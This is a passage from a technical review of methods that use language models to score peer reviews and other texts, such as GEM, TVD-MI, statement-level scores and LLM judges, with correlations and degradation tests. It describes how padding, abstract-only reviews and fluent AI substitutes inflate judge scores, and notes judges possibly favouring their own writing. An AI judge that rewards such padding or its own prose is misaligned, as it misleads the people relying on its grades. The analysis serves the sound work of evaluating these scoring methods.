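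True mutual information is also symmetric, because x provides as much information about y as y does about x. GEM scores are not guaranteed to be symmetric. Xu and colleagues checked this on 5,328 pairs of reviews by computing each pair's joint probability twice, starting from a different review each time, and the two results had a correlation of 0.943. This is weaker evidence of symmetry than it looks, because two long reviews have a low joint probability whichever comes first. Differences in length alone would produce a high correlation, even if the GEM scores in the two directions often disagreed.

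GEM-S puts a synopsis in the prompt in steps 2 and 3, and the evaluator has to choose what serves as the synopsis. Xu and colleagues used the abstract for conference papers, a short abstract written by GPT-4o for student projects, and the restaurant's Yelp categories for restaurant reviews.

Xu and colleagues also tried a longer synopsis for conference papers, which added the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's authors state. This matters because a reviewer can copy a "limitations" paragraph without evaluating anything. Several large AI models beat the average human reviewer on GEM and on GEM-S with the abstract, but the human reviewers scored highest with the longer synopsis. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models were good at retrieving what the authors had said, while humans tended not to repeat it. If so, the choice of synopsis can determine whether such copying counts as useful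 work.

### TVD-MI

TVD-MI requires no token probabilities and no rewriting. The evaluator builds two kinds of pairs. A matched pair contains the candidate's report and a peer's report on the same task, and a mismatched pair contains reports on different tasks. For each pair, the evaluator asks a language model whether the two reports appear to come from the same source. The model may reason before it answers, but only the final answer counts. Then

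TVD-MI = true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1

This is the guessing game described earlier, with a language model as the critic. If the model is right about 45 of 50 matched pairs and 48 of 50 mismatched ones, the true-positive rate is 0.90, the true-negative rate is 0.96 and the score is 0.86. A model that always answered "same source" would score 0, with a true-positive rate of 1 and a true-negative rate of 0.

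To score a single review, Xu and colleagues (2026) count each "same source" answer as ½ and each "different" answer as −½, then subtract the mismatched pair's value from the matched pair's. With one pair of each kind, the score can only be 1, 0 or −1. They average over four mismatched pairs to reduce noise, which allows steps of a quarter. The single matched pair still accounts for most of the result, so one wrong answer about it can make a careful review look worthless.

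The question's difficulty depends on where the mismatched reports come from. For reviews of ICLR papers, Xu and colleagues drew them from the whole conference sample. Very few other ICLR papers are about initialization and symmetric functions, so the abstract-only review should score about as well as the careful one just by naming the topic.

An evaluator could make the question harder by drawing mismatched reports from similar tasks, because the topic alone would no longer reveal the answer. Xu and colleagues did this to some extent in two other datasets, taking mismatched student reviews from the same class and mismatched answers from the same broad subject, such as math or technology.

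### The statement-level score

The statement-level score keeps the contrast between matched and mismatched reports but replaces the single question with many smaller ones. First, a language model splits the peer's report into separate claims. For each claim, the evaluator asks the model whether the candidate's report supports it. The evaluator then does the same with the claims from reports on unrelated tasks. The candidate's own report stays whole throughout. The score is

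share of the peer's claims supported − share of the unrelated claims supported

Suppose the peer's review contains four claims: the paper is about learning symmetric functions, the result was already known, the method may not extend to harder problems, and the writing is clear. The unrelated review also contains four claims: the paper is about robot grippers, the experiments use only one kind of object, the subject is timely, and the writing is clear.

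| Review | Peer's claims supported | Unrelated claims supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Abstract-only | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Padded | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 |

The padded review supports more of the peer's claims than the abstract-only review does, because it mentions the topic and praises the writing. But its praise also supports two of the claims about the gripper paper, and the subtraction brings its score down to 0.

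This cancellation is exact only on average. Suppose a worker adds the same generic praise to every review, and this praise supports a fifth of the claims in a typical review. Over many papers, it adds an average of 0.2 to both the first and second shares, so the expected gain is 0. On any one paper, the peer may praise the writing when the unrelated reviewers don't, and the filler then raises the worker's score.

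The cancellation also depends on which unrelated reviews the evaluator picks. A sentence such as "the authors should compare against stronger baselines" fits many machine-learning papers, so it cancels if the unrelated reviews are also of machine-learning papers. It would earn credit if they came from history journals.

GEM does not subtract mismatched reports, so it handles filler differently. Filler earns nothing only if the model predicts the peer's list no better when given the filler than when given "Not Available". This depends on how well the model ignores irrelevant text.

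Splitting the reports into claims discards information, such as how one claim supports another. Xu and colleagues justify it by arguing that language models tend to reason more reliably about one fact than about a long passage. Splitting should also help break the tie between the careful review and the abstract-only review under TVD-MI, because naming the topic now earns credit for only one claim out of several.

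The score's formula gives it two weaknesses. It counts how many of the peer's claims the candidate covers, but it doesn't check the candidate's other claims. A reviewer could add ten false criticisms to the careful review without lowering its score, unless those criticisms matched unrelated reviews. The formula also gives every claim the same weight, so stating the paper's topic counts as much as pointing out that its main result is old.

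### ElicitationGPT

Wu and Hartline's *ElicitationGPT* (2024) scores a text against a gold reference instead of a peer's report. It asks a language model questions to turn the comparison of the two texts into a problem of scoring forecasts, then applies a proper scoring rule.

A simple proper rule shows how this discourages bluffing. Suppose 30 percent of gold reviews report an error in the paper's proof. The score is 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the gold review reports an error and 0 if it doesn't. A reviewer who didn't check the proof and honestly forecasts 30 percent has an expected score of 0.79. If she instead declares the proof correct, a forecast of 0, her expected score is 0.70. A reviewer who checked and knows the answer scores 1.

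According to Robertson and Koyejo, ElicitationGPT needs a reference text but not token probabilities. The main constraint is the reference, which an editor with three reviews of unknown quality would not have. A teacher who has marked some of the projects herself could use ElicitationGPT to score the students who reviewed those projects.

### The prompts for direct grading

In the GEM paper, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full text of the paper and the review, but no other reviews. Their prompt lists four criteria, adapted from existing indicators of review quality:

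- Understanding: whether the reviewer clearly understands the paper's contributions, methods and results.
- Coverage: whether the review addresses all the major aspects of the paper.
- Substantiation: whether the reviewer backs up comments with specific examples or references from the paper.
- Constructiveness: whether the review suggests improvements or identifies areas to strengthen.

The judge analyses the review on each criterion, writes an overall assessment and then gives one score from 0 to 10, where 5 is average. No criterion directly covers whether the reviewer's criticisms are correct. A judge with access to the paper could check them, but the prompt doesn't require it to.

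This judge graded the original review, but GEM used the rewritten list. If the judge gives polished prose higher scores and GEM doesn't, some of the difference could come from the rewriting rather than from measuring information. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by also giving the judge the rewritten lists.

Robertson and Koyejo's setup avoids this problem because they used GPT-4o-mini both as the pairwise judge and to answer the "same source?" question for TVD-MI. When the judge doesn't see the source document, the two methods therefore differ mainly in the question the model is given. The source-informed judge also has an advantage, because the model answering the TVD-MI question never sees the document.

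The win rates the judge gives depend on the mix of workers. Robertson and Koyejo simulated about 30 workers for each kind of task, so each response faced about 29 opponents, some faithful and others lazy or deceptive. A mediocre summary wins often if most of the others are worse, so win rates from different groups of workers can't be compared directly.

Xu and colleagues (2026) gave one language model judge a reference, but even that judge had less information than TVD-MI and the statement-level score, which also use unrelated reports.

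### Four design choices

Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the scores that estimate mutual information as combinations of four choices.

Computing a score involves four choices. The first is the information measure, either Shannon or total variation. The second is the estimator, the formula that turns the language model's output into a score. The third is the unit of text, which can be tokens, claims or whole reports. The fourth is the prediction method, which uses either token probabilities or the model's answers to questions.

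As before, r is how many times more likely the peer's report becomes given the candidate's. A direct estimator plugs an estimate of r into the formula for the information measure, as GEM does with log r. A variational estimator instead uses a critic, a function meant to give high values to matched pairs and low values to mismatched ones, and subtracts a penalty based on the mismatched pairs. For total variation, the critic only has to determine whether r is above or below 1, so a yes-or-no question is enough. For Shannon information, it has to estimate how large r is.

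Both estimators estimate the same average, but they can give individual reports very different scores. One direct formula for total variation is ½|1 − 1/r|. A candidate whose report makes the peer's report four times as likely (r = 4) gets 0.375, while one whose report makes it a quarter as likely (r = 1/4) gets 1.5. The average over all reports is correct, but an individual reviewer gets a higher grade for contradicting the peer. This may help explain why, in Xu and colleagues' tests, the direct total-variation scores that relied on a model's answers correlated negatively with human grades on both sets of student reviews.

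With the variational formula for Shannon information, one accidental resemblance to an unrelated report can outweigh a good match with the peer. The score is 1 + log r for the matched pair, minus r for the mismatched pair, with natural logarithms. If r is 8 for both pairs, the score is 1 + 2.08 − 8 = −4.92.

Token probabilities work only with tokens, while the model's answers work with either claims or whole reports, so there are three combinations of text unit and prediction method. Combining these with two measures and two estimators gives twelve possible scores. Earlier papers had proposed three of them: GEM, the judgment version of GPPM, and TVD-MI. The statement-level score is among the nine new ones. The table places GEM-S and the token version of GPPM according to their formulas. ElicitationGPT and direct grading are outside the scheme because they don't estimate mutual information.

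| Score | Information measure | Estimator | Unit of text | Prediction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPPM, token version | Shannon, without the baseline | Direct | Token | Token probabilities |
| GPPM, judgment version | Shannon | Direct | Claim | Answers on a scale |
| GEM | Shannon | Direct | Token | Token probabilities |
| GEM-S | Shannon, given a synopsis | Direct | Token | Token probabilities |
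| TVD-MI | Total variation | Variational | Whole report | Yes-or-no answers |
| Statement-level score | Total variation | Variational | Claim | Yes-or-no answers |
| ElicitationGPT | None (proper scoring rule) | – | – | Answers to questions |
| Direct grading | None (quality) | – | Whole report | A grade or a choice |

GEM and TVD-MI differ in all four columns, so if one does better in an experiment, the result can't show which difference was responsible. TVD-MI and the statement-level score differ only in the unit of text, so a comparison between them is much easier to interpret, provided the same model answers the questions for both.

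## Agreement with human grades

The simplest test of a score is whether it ranks ordinary work the way a person would. Ordinary work here means work that nobody has altered or written to impress a scorer. A language model judge did best on this test in both studies by Xu and colleagues. The importance of that result depends on what the human graders were rewarding.

### One class and one instructor

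In 2024, Xu and colleagues used about 180 reviews that students in a graduate machine-learning class had written of each other's project proposals. There were 30 proposals with at least four reviews each. Each review covered the project's strengths, its weaknesses or likely roadblocks, and ideas for improvement. An instructor gave every review an A, B or C for the quality of its written feedback.

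A typical review had about five peers for the elicitation scores. The judge was GPT-4o, using the prompt described earlier. BARTScore and BERTScore are older automatic methods that compare a text with a reference.

| Score | Spearman correlation with the instructor's grades |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 0.537 |
| GEM-S | 0.479 |
| GEM | 0.431 |
| GEM without the rewriting step | 0.300 |
| BARTScore, recall version | 0.164 |
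| BERTScore | −0.061 |
| BARTScore, precision version | −0.511 |

The judge had the highest correlation with human grades, at 0.537 compared with 0.479 for GEM-S, but this difference could easily be chance. The 2026 study lists 165 reviews for this dataset, and with a sample of that size, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.38 to 0.61.

The three versions of GEM rank as the theory predicts. Removing shared style raises the correlation with human grades, and conditioning on a synopsis raises it a bit more. But the benefit depends on which model does the rewriting. When Xu and colleagues rewrote with the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 instead of GPT-4o, GEM's correlation dropped from 0.433 to 0.274, slightly worse than without rewriting. That drop is larger than the gap between GEM and the judge.

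The strangest number in the table is the −0.511 for the precision version of BARTScore. This version measures how probable the candidate's own text is, given the reference. In the same paper's tests on altered reviews, it went up when sentences disappeared and down when filler was added, so it seems to work largely as a measure of brevity. If so, its strong negative correlation means that the instructor tended to give longer reviews better grades, and simply counting words might have done about as well as GPT-4o. (This is a guess, because the baselines don't include a word count.)

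### Four rated datasets

The 2026 study by Xu and colleagues repeats the comparison with more data and newer judges. Four of its seven datasets have a numerical human rating for each item:

- 534 student reviews from several classes, which Wu and Hartline collected for ElicitationGPT
- 165 student reviews from the class described above
- 800 summaries from SummEval, a standard collection of rated summaries
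- 400 automatically generated answers to medical questions, from a collection called MedAESQA

Xu and colleagues tried Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini as judges. They classify these judges as reference-based metrics, whereas the 2024 judge used no reference. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

| Dataset | Reference | Best judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | GEM | TVD-MI | Statement-level score |
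|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student reviews, several classes | Gold | 0.539 | 0.462 | 0.460 | 0.286 | 0.201 |
| Student reviews, one class | Peer | 0.631 | 0.569 | 0.475 | 0.042 | 0.468 |
| SummEval | Gold | 0.477 | 0.400 | 0.138 | 0.140 | 0.208 |
| MedAESQA | Gold | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.113 | 0.110 | 0.228 |

The best judge leads on every dataset. GPT-5-mini is the best judge on the first three and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the medical answers.

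A correlation can be converted into how often the score and the human rater would put two randomly chosen items in the same order. If scores and ratings both followed bell curves, they would agree on about 72 percent of pairs at a correlation of 0.631 and about 66 percent at 0.475. At 0.208, they would agree on about 57 percent, which is not much better than the 50 percent expected by chance.

TVD-MI and the statement-level score also used Claude Haiku 4.5, so comparing their columns with the Haiku column shows the effect of asking the same model a different question. On all four datasets, Haiku's direct grades agreed better with human grades than either score did. GEM had to use probabilities from the much smaller Llama 3.1, which may explain part of its lower agreement. It still tied with Haiku's direct grades on the larger set of student reviews.

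The elicitation scores do reasonably well on student reviews and badly on summaries. One likely reason is that SummEval's raters scored coherence and fluency as well as relevance and consistency with the article, and the study averages over all of these. A score that measures shared information shouldn't be expected to track fluency, and GEM is designed to discard style. But this can't be the whole explanation, because BERTScore, which also compares the summary with a reference, reached 0.252 on SummEval, higher than any of the twelve mutual-information scores in the study.

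TVD-MI's correlation of 0.042 on the single-class reviews is the worst result in the table. It tests only whether two reviews concern the same proposal. Most students presumably made that obvious, so most of the class would get the same score and couldn't be ranked. Splitting the reference into claims seems to fix this, since the statement-level score reached 0.468 on the same reviews. However, it did worse than TVD-MI on the other set of student reviews.

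Some of the smaller gaps are uncertain. On the medical answers, the best judge's lead over the statement-level score (0.315 against 0.228) could be chance, and GPT-4o-mini, at 0.208, was behind the statement-level score. Picking the best of four judges after seeing the results also overstates the judges' agreement with human grades. Selection also inflates the elicitation scores' agreement, because Xu and colleagues chose these three after comparing all twelve on the same ratings. The lead on SummEval is too big for chance or selection to explain.

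Only one of the four datasets uses peer references, so all the evidence in these two studies that comparing a text with *ordinary* peer work agrees with human ratings comes from one class with one instructor. GEM's result there (0.475) is about the same as its result with gold references on the other student reviews (0.460). This is encouraging, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to show that peer references are as good as gold ones.

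### What the graders were rewarding

No score could reach a correlation of 1 with these ratings, because human ratings are noisy. Suppose two instructors grade the same reviews and their grades have a correlation of 0.6. If their errors are independent, even a perfect measure of quality would correlate at only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) with either instructor's grades. Some of the gap between 0.631 and 1 therefore comes from the instructor's error, not the judge's.

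Random noise affects every method. A systematic bias is worse, because it can favour one method over another.

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, 2023) tested for one such bias with a randomized experiment at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They picked one review of each of ten papers and wrote a padded version of each review by hand. They repeated section headings as introductory sentences, restated the summary in other sections, wrote out answers to the form's multiple-choice questions, and copied the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding new content.

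They then recruited 458 people who had reviewed or handled other papers at the conference and had not seen these reviews. Each person had access to the paper and rated either the original review or the padded one. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale. A randomly chosen rating of a padded review was higher than one of its original 64 percent of the time (counting ties as half), compared with the 50 percent expected from unbiased raters.

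The bias also appeared in each of the four criteria, which evaluators rated on a 5-point scale:

| Criterion | Increase from padding |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness | 0.37 |
| Substantiation | 0.31 |
| Understanding | 0.25 |

These are the same four criteria that the GPT-4o judge used in 2024. The large effect on coverage is a particular problem for detecting shirked work, because a reviewer can produce this kind of padding without reading past the abstract. The effect was somewhat smaller (0.39 points) among the more senior evaluators, who oversee the reviewers of many papers. *WarrantScore* (2026), which proposes an automatic measure of how well reviewers back up their claims, likewise argues that word count should not affect review scores.

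Ratings also depend on who gives them. In a larger, non-randomized part of the study, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews recommending rejection of their own papers 1.4 points lower than reviews recommending acceptance, after controlling for review length and quality. An instructor grading student reviews has no such stake, but might well share the preference for length.

Human ratings and review length still have some value as measures of review quality. Goldberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment at a medical journal in which researchers planted flaws in a fictitious manuscript and sent it out for review. Editors' ratings of the reviews correlated somewhat with how many of the flaws each reviewer had reported. Another study they cite found that accepted articles with longer reviews later got more citations, which may mean that longer reviews are often better.

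A good correlation with human grades on ordinary work is weak evidence that a judge can catch shirkers. Suppose a judge only counted words. If students don't know this, those who work hardest will tend to write the most, so the judge's grades will agree fairly well with the instructor's. Once students find out, a lazy one can raise their grade by pasting in the abstract and writing three paragraphs of introduction. The correlation measured before they found out doesn't show that the judge can be fooled this way.

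A shared bias can also make the judge look better than it is. If the instructor and the judge both favor longer reviews, they will agree more for a reason unrelated to effort. GEM benefits less from this because it first reduces each review to a list of short judgments. Some of the judge's lead may therefore come from sharing human mistakes, but we can't tell how much from the published correlations. An evaluator could find out by comparing only reviews of similar length, or by having several people rate the rewritten lists instead of the original prose.

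A correlation over the whole ranking can also be high when a judge fails to detect shirked work. Suppose ten reviews differ in quality and only the worst was shirked. If a judge puts the other nine in the right order but ranks the shirked one fifth, the Spearman correlation is still 0.82, which is higher than any in the tables above.

### Sound incentives and accurate scores

The proofs for elicitation scores concern what a worker can expect on average. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) argue that this isn't enough when the score is somebody's grade, because an 80 percent chance of an A and a 20 percent chance of an F is not the same as a B. They say a mechanism has "measurement integrity" if its rewards reliably measure the quality of each worker's reports.

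The one-word reviews from the section on the proofs show that a score can reward honesty on average and still rank individual reviewers wrongly. An honest reviewer there has a positive average score, while a classmate who accepts every paper unread gets exactly zero. But over ten papers, with one peer per paper, the honest reviewer has about a 19 percent chance of a total below zero, which would give her a lower grade than the classmate.

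Ten assignments is a realistic number, since Burrell and Schoenebeck note that students typically complete around ten in a course and grade three to six submissions for each. They tested peer prediction mechanisms in a simulated course and on four semesters of real peer-grading data. Most of the mechanisms measured the quality of students' grading no better than simple baselines did. Those that measured it best were also highly vulnerable to students who reported strategically. Adding a statistical model of how graders behave made some mechanisms both more accurate and less vulnerable, so the trade-off may not be inevitable.

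These mechanisms handled grades chosen from a short list of options, not prose, so the result doesn't carry over directly to GEM or TVD-MI. A page of text gives an evaluator much more information than a single grade does.

Even so, the 2026 correlations show a similar gap between theory and measurement. All twelve mutual-information scores in that study estimate a quantity that obeys the data-processing inequality, but their correlations with the instructor's grades on the single-class reviews ran from −0.396 to 0.475. GEM had the highest correlation, and a score that uses the same token probabilities in a different formula was near the bottom, at −0.355. TVD-MI barely correlates with the grades, although every attempt to inflate it in the study's manipulation tests failed.

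Averaging over more peers and more tasks should help. In the one-word example, tripling the number of papers from ten to thirty only lowers the honest reviewer's chance of a negative total from 19 percent to about 13 percent. A journal editor with two reviews of one paper can't get even this small improvement.

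## Tests that remove content from the work

To test whether a scoring method can catch shirkers, researchers can take real work, remove some of its content and score it again. The method should give the second version a lower score. This test is more direct than checking agreement with human grades on ordinary work, which doesn't show how a score changes when a worker does less.

### Three ways to hollow out a review

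In 2024, Xu and colleagues ran this test on 300 randomly chosen papers from the ICLR 2023 conference. For each paper they took three human reviews, one as the candidate and two as references. They then degraded the candidate in three ways:

- Sentence deletion: within each section of the review, keep the first, third and fifth sentences and so on, and delete the rest.
- Deletion and completion: delete the same sentences, then have GPT-4o fill each gap with a sentence in the same style that adds no significant information.
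- Abstract-only review: discard the human review and substitute one that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote after seeing only the paper's abstract.

The table gives the change in each average score as a standardized mean difference (d). All nine changes are statistically significant.

| Degradation | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence deletion | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Deletion and completion | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
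| Abstract-only review | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |

The judge's ratings change most when sentences are visibly missing. But it rates reviews written from only the abstract above human reviews, even though it had the full text of every paper.

(The paper also gives figures for GEM without the rewriting step. The same three numbers, with the same confidence intervals, appear there for the degradations and again for three quite different changes. This looks like a copying error, so I would ignore them.)

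### Visible gaps and fluent substitutes

Deleting every other sentence makes a review shorter and disjointed, and leaves some claims without evidence. The judge's criteria include coverage and substantiation, so much of this damage lowers the score.

GEM detects less of the damage because its rewriting step discards most of the supporting detail anyway. For example, deleting the sentence that cites the textbook exercise does not change the line about the lack of novelty.

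Filling the gaps helps to separate content from form, because the filler restores the length and flow but not the content. The judge's drop then shrinks from 1.29 to 0.42, so about two thirds of its reaction to the deletions was probably a reaction to form. (GPT-4o wrote the filler as well as grading it, which may have made the judge more lenient.)

A judge that only counted words would also do well on sentence deletion. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore argues that a valid judge's verdict must change when an edit changes the content and stay the same when an edit changes only the form. The paper proves that a result on the first condition can't be interpreted without a result on the second. It also finds that simple programs using only surface form can reproduce 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public collections.

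The abstract-only reviews had a lot of structure because the prompt told Claude to give at least four reasons to accept the paper and four to reject it, each with "detailed arguments and evidence from the paper", although Claude had only the abstract. A review like that contains something relevant to each of the judge's four criteria.

The prompt didn't require the judge to check the supposed evidence against the paper, and that evidence may well have contained mistakes. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) reports that ChatGPT sometimes criticized papers for limitations they didn't have when it saw only the abstract, but not when it saw the full text.

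Coverage is also easy to fake from an abstract. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) measures a review's completeness as the share of the paper's claims that the review mentions. The researchers excluded the review form's summary box because several real reviewers had just rephrased the abstract there. A good abstract lists all the paper's contributions, so those reviews would have looked complete. Anyone who uses a judge to grade coverage could do the same.

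Some of the judge's +0.72 may instead be a preference for AI prose over human prose. On one set of news articles, Robertson and Koyejo found that judges gave the human reference summaries the lowest scores. The abstract-only test changes both the author and the effort, so it can't separate the two explanations. A cleaner test would compare two reviews by Claude 3 Sonnet, one based on the abstract and one on the whole paper.

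The GEM results also confound authorship with effort, but this is less worrying because several large AI models outscored the average human reviewer on GEM when they had the full paper. A review therefore doesn't lose points on GEM just because an AI wrote it.

Comparing a review with a peer's review does not by itself catch the substitutes. BERTScore, which also uses a reference, rose by 0.84 on the abstract-only reviews, more than the judge's score did.

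### Why the synopsis matters

GEM-S penalizes the abstract-only reviews about three times as heavily as GEM does. The theory predicts this, because an abstract-only review still contains some information and only GEM-S discounts what the abstract reveals. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), a language model compared 100 papers with each other, and its results agreed with human judgments nearly as well when it saw only abstracts as when it saw full texts. The correlation ranged from about 0.30 to 0.66 with abstracts and from 0.40 to 0.70 with full texts, depending on the setting.

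GEM's small penalty is also fragile. It shrank to a barely significant 0.08 when Xu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 instead of GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews. It shrank to 0.04, which is not significant, when they fine-tuned the predicting model on reviews of 1,000 other ICLR 2023 papers. The GEM-S penalty was still 0.33 and 0.36 in these two variants. GEM-S is therefore the better choice for someone mainly worried about reviewers who read only the abstract.

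The fine-tuning result fits the theory somewhat poorly. Training on real reviews should bring the model's probabilities closer to the true ones, which makes the guarantee tighter according to the proofs. But the penalties for all three degradations shrank under both GEM and GEM-S. For example, GEM's penalty for sentence deletion fell from 0.40 to 0.16. Fine-tuning may have made scores vary more between reviews, which would reduce d, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

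### Filler that raised the score

The table contains a violation of the data-processing inequality. When GPT-4o filled the gaps, it saw only the remaining sentences, and not the paper or the peer's review. The filled review therefore can't contain more true information about the peer's review than the gappy one did. Yet filling the gaps recovered about a quarter of GEM's loss and half of GEM-S's loss. (These shares are approximate, because each d uses a slightly different standard deviation.)

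This doesn't look like chance, since GEM's loss also shrank with the Llama rewriting (from 0.57 to 0.32) and on restaurant reviews (from 0.39 to 0.24). My best guess is that language models find a review with gaps harder to use, and tidying it lets them recover information that was already there. Alternatively, the extra lines may make the list look more like a real reviewer's. Either way, someone who has a chatbot expand half-finished notes into a full review will regain some, but not all, of the lost credit.

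### Reviews of the wrong restaurant

Xu and colleagues repeated the two deletion tests on reviews of 300 restaurants from Yelp, with similar results. A restaurant has no abstract, so for the third test they replaced each review with a review of a different restaurant.

Reviewing the wrong restaurant lowered GEM by 0.52 and GEM-S by 0.28, but the judge's score by only 0.20. Deleting every other sentence had lowered the judge's score by 1.25, about six times as much. The judge presumably had little to check the reviews against, since a restaurant has no full text. GEM-S fell less than GEM because its synopsis already lists the type of restaurant.

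### Thirty-seven tests on seven datasets

The 2026 study by Xu and colleagues extends these tests to the four datasets with human ratings and three others: reviews from ICLR 2026, a small set of summaries called SPACE, and a set of long answers to questions called LFQA-E. It uses six degradations:

- Sentence deletion, as before.
- Deletion and completion, as before.
- Random replacement: substitute an output from a different task.
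- Ultra-concise compression: shrink the output to a very short version.
- Opinion flip: reverse the opinion in a review.
- Surface report: substitute a fluent output that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from thin material, such as a paper's abstract, the opening of a news article, or a question.

Opinion flips apply only to the three sets of reviews, and one dataset has no surface reports, which leaves 37 tests. A method misses a test if its average score doesn't fall significantly.

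| Degradation | Tests | Statement-level score | GEM | TVD-MI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence deletion | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion and completion | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random replacement | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ultra-concise compression | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinion flip | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
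| Surface report | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total misses | 37 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Except on surface reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the statement-level score both pass every test. A strong judge with a reference is therefore good at detecting when content has been removed from existing work. The weakest judge, GPT-4o-mini, is much less reliable. On two of the three sets of reviews, it didn't significantly penalize a review of the wrong paper or project, even though it had a relevant review for comparison.

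TVD-MI misses some changes because it relies on a single "same source?" question. On the ICLR 2026 reviews, substituting a review of another paper lowered TVD-MI by about 9 standard deviations. Reversing the reviewer's opinion lowered it by 0.05 and substituting a surface report by 0.12, and neither drop was significant. Compression raised TVD-MI by 0.19 on SummEval's summaries and 0.34 on the medical answers, perhaps because the topic of a very short text is easier to identify.

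The statement-level score had 3 misses, compared with 15 for TVD-MI. Splitting the reference into claims probably explains most of this improvement. In the student reviews from several classes, for example, flipping the opinion lowered TVD-MI by 0.21 and the statement-level score by 0.84.

### When the substitute may be good work

Surface reports are the hardest test for every method and the one that most resembles real shirking. The next table shows the changes for the two strongest judges.

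| Dataset | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | Methods with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student reviews, one class | −1.65 | −1.52 | All |
| ICLR 2026 reviews | +0.05 | +0.03 | Statement-level score only |
| SummEval | +0.28 | +0.12 | GEM only |
| SPACE | −2.51 | −1.28 | All |
| LFQA-E | +0.69 | +0.51 | None |
| MedAESQA | +1.18 | +1.01 | None |

The elicitation scores either fell or stayed about the same, whereas the judges often graded the surface reports higher than the originals. The totals in the previous table don't show this difference, because a flat score and a large increase both count as misses.

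On the ICLR reviews, these judges no longer show the large preference for abstract-based reviews that GPT-4o had in 2024. They are newer models, and they compared each review with a peer's review instead of with the paper. The conference year and who wrote the substitute reviews also changed, so we can't tell which change reduced the preference. But a judge that grades a review of the abstract the same as a review of the paper won't catch a reviewer who skipped the paper.

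Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the surface reports and also judged them, so it may have favoured its own writing. It raised their grades more than GPT-5-mini did on SummEval (0.47 against 0.12), LFQA-E (0.81 against 0.51) and MedAESQA (1.21 against 1.01). But GPT-5-mini comes from a different company and still gave large increases on both sets of answers, so self-preference can't fully explain the higher grades.

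I think the increases on LFQA-E and MedAESQA are weak evidence against the judges. Someone answering a question normally has only the question to work from, and Haiku had that plus what it had learned in training. Its answer to a medical question could easily be better than the automatic answer it replaced. The elicitation scores hardly changed on these two datasets, which suggests that Haiku's answers had about as much in common with the accepted answers as the originals did. There may therefore have been no missing information for any method to penalize.

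Without these two tests, the statement-level score misses 1 of 35, Sonnet misses 2, and GEM, Haiku and GPT-5-mini miss 3 each. The order barely changes, but the differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence. The SummEval test has a milder version of the same problem, because news articles usually put the main facts in the opening.

### From an average fall to one suspicious review

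All these results are averages over many outputs, and most of them compare each output with its own degraded version. This makes small effects easy to detect. GEM's drop of 0.19 on the abstract-only reviews is clearly significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.26. An editor with one suspicious review doesn't have a careful version by the same reviewer, so she can compare the review's score only with those of other people's reviews.

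If scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, the AUC for the abstract-only reviews is about 0.55 for GEM, 0.66 for GEM-S and 0.31 for the 2024 judge. The AUC for sentence deletion is about 0.61 for GEM and 0.82 for the judge.

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 reviews, and 100 of the reviewers read only the abstract. The organizers set the GEM-S threshold so that it flags 5 percent of the honest reviews. Under the same bell-curve assumption, they would flag about 14 of the 100 shirkers and 45 of the 900 honest reviewers, so about three quarters of the reviewers they flag would be honest. With the 2024 judge and a threshold set the same way, they would catch about one shirker.

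The Yelp results suggest that this isn't only because abstract-only reviews contain some information. A review of the wrong restaurant should contain almost nothing about the right one, yet GEM's score drops by 0.52 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of only about 0.64. Honest reviews vary enough in score to hide even a complete loss of relevant content. TVD-MI is an exception on conference papers, where its score drops by 9 standard deviations for reviews of the wrong paper. That should be enough to identify nearly every such review individually.

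Averaging scores over ten abstract-only reviews by the same person would raise the AUC for GEM-S from 0.66 to about 0.90, if a reviewer's scores vary independently from one paper to the next. That assumption is optimistic, since some careful reviewers may consistently notice things their peers don't.

Subtler omissions are harder to catch, even with the intact version available. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports tests of eight judge designs on AI-written clinical notes, each paired with an unaltered version. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the altered note had added or changed content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it left something out. The best design reached only 0.68 when the missing fact was critical, and 0.53 when a fact appeared twice in a note and only one mention was missing.

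A reviewer who skips the proofs leaves this kind of gap. The reviewer may still mention a theorem in the summary without indicating that they never checked its proof.

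## Tests that add persuasive but empty text

A worker with little to say can pad the text, polish it or change its tone to try to make it seem more substantial. A chatbot can make any of these changes in seconds. They should not raise a score meant to catch shirked work, so researchers apply them to real work and check whether the average score goes up.

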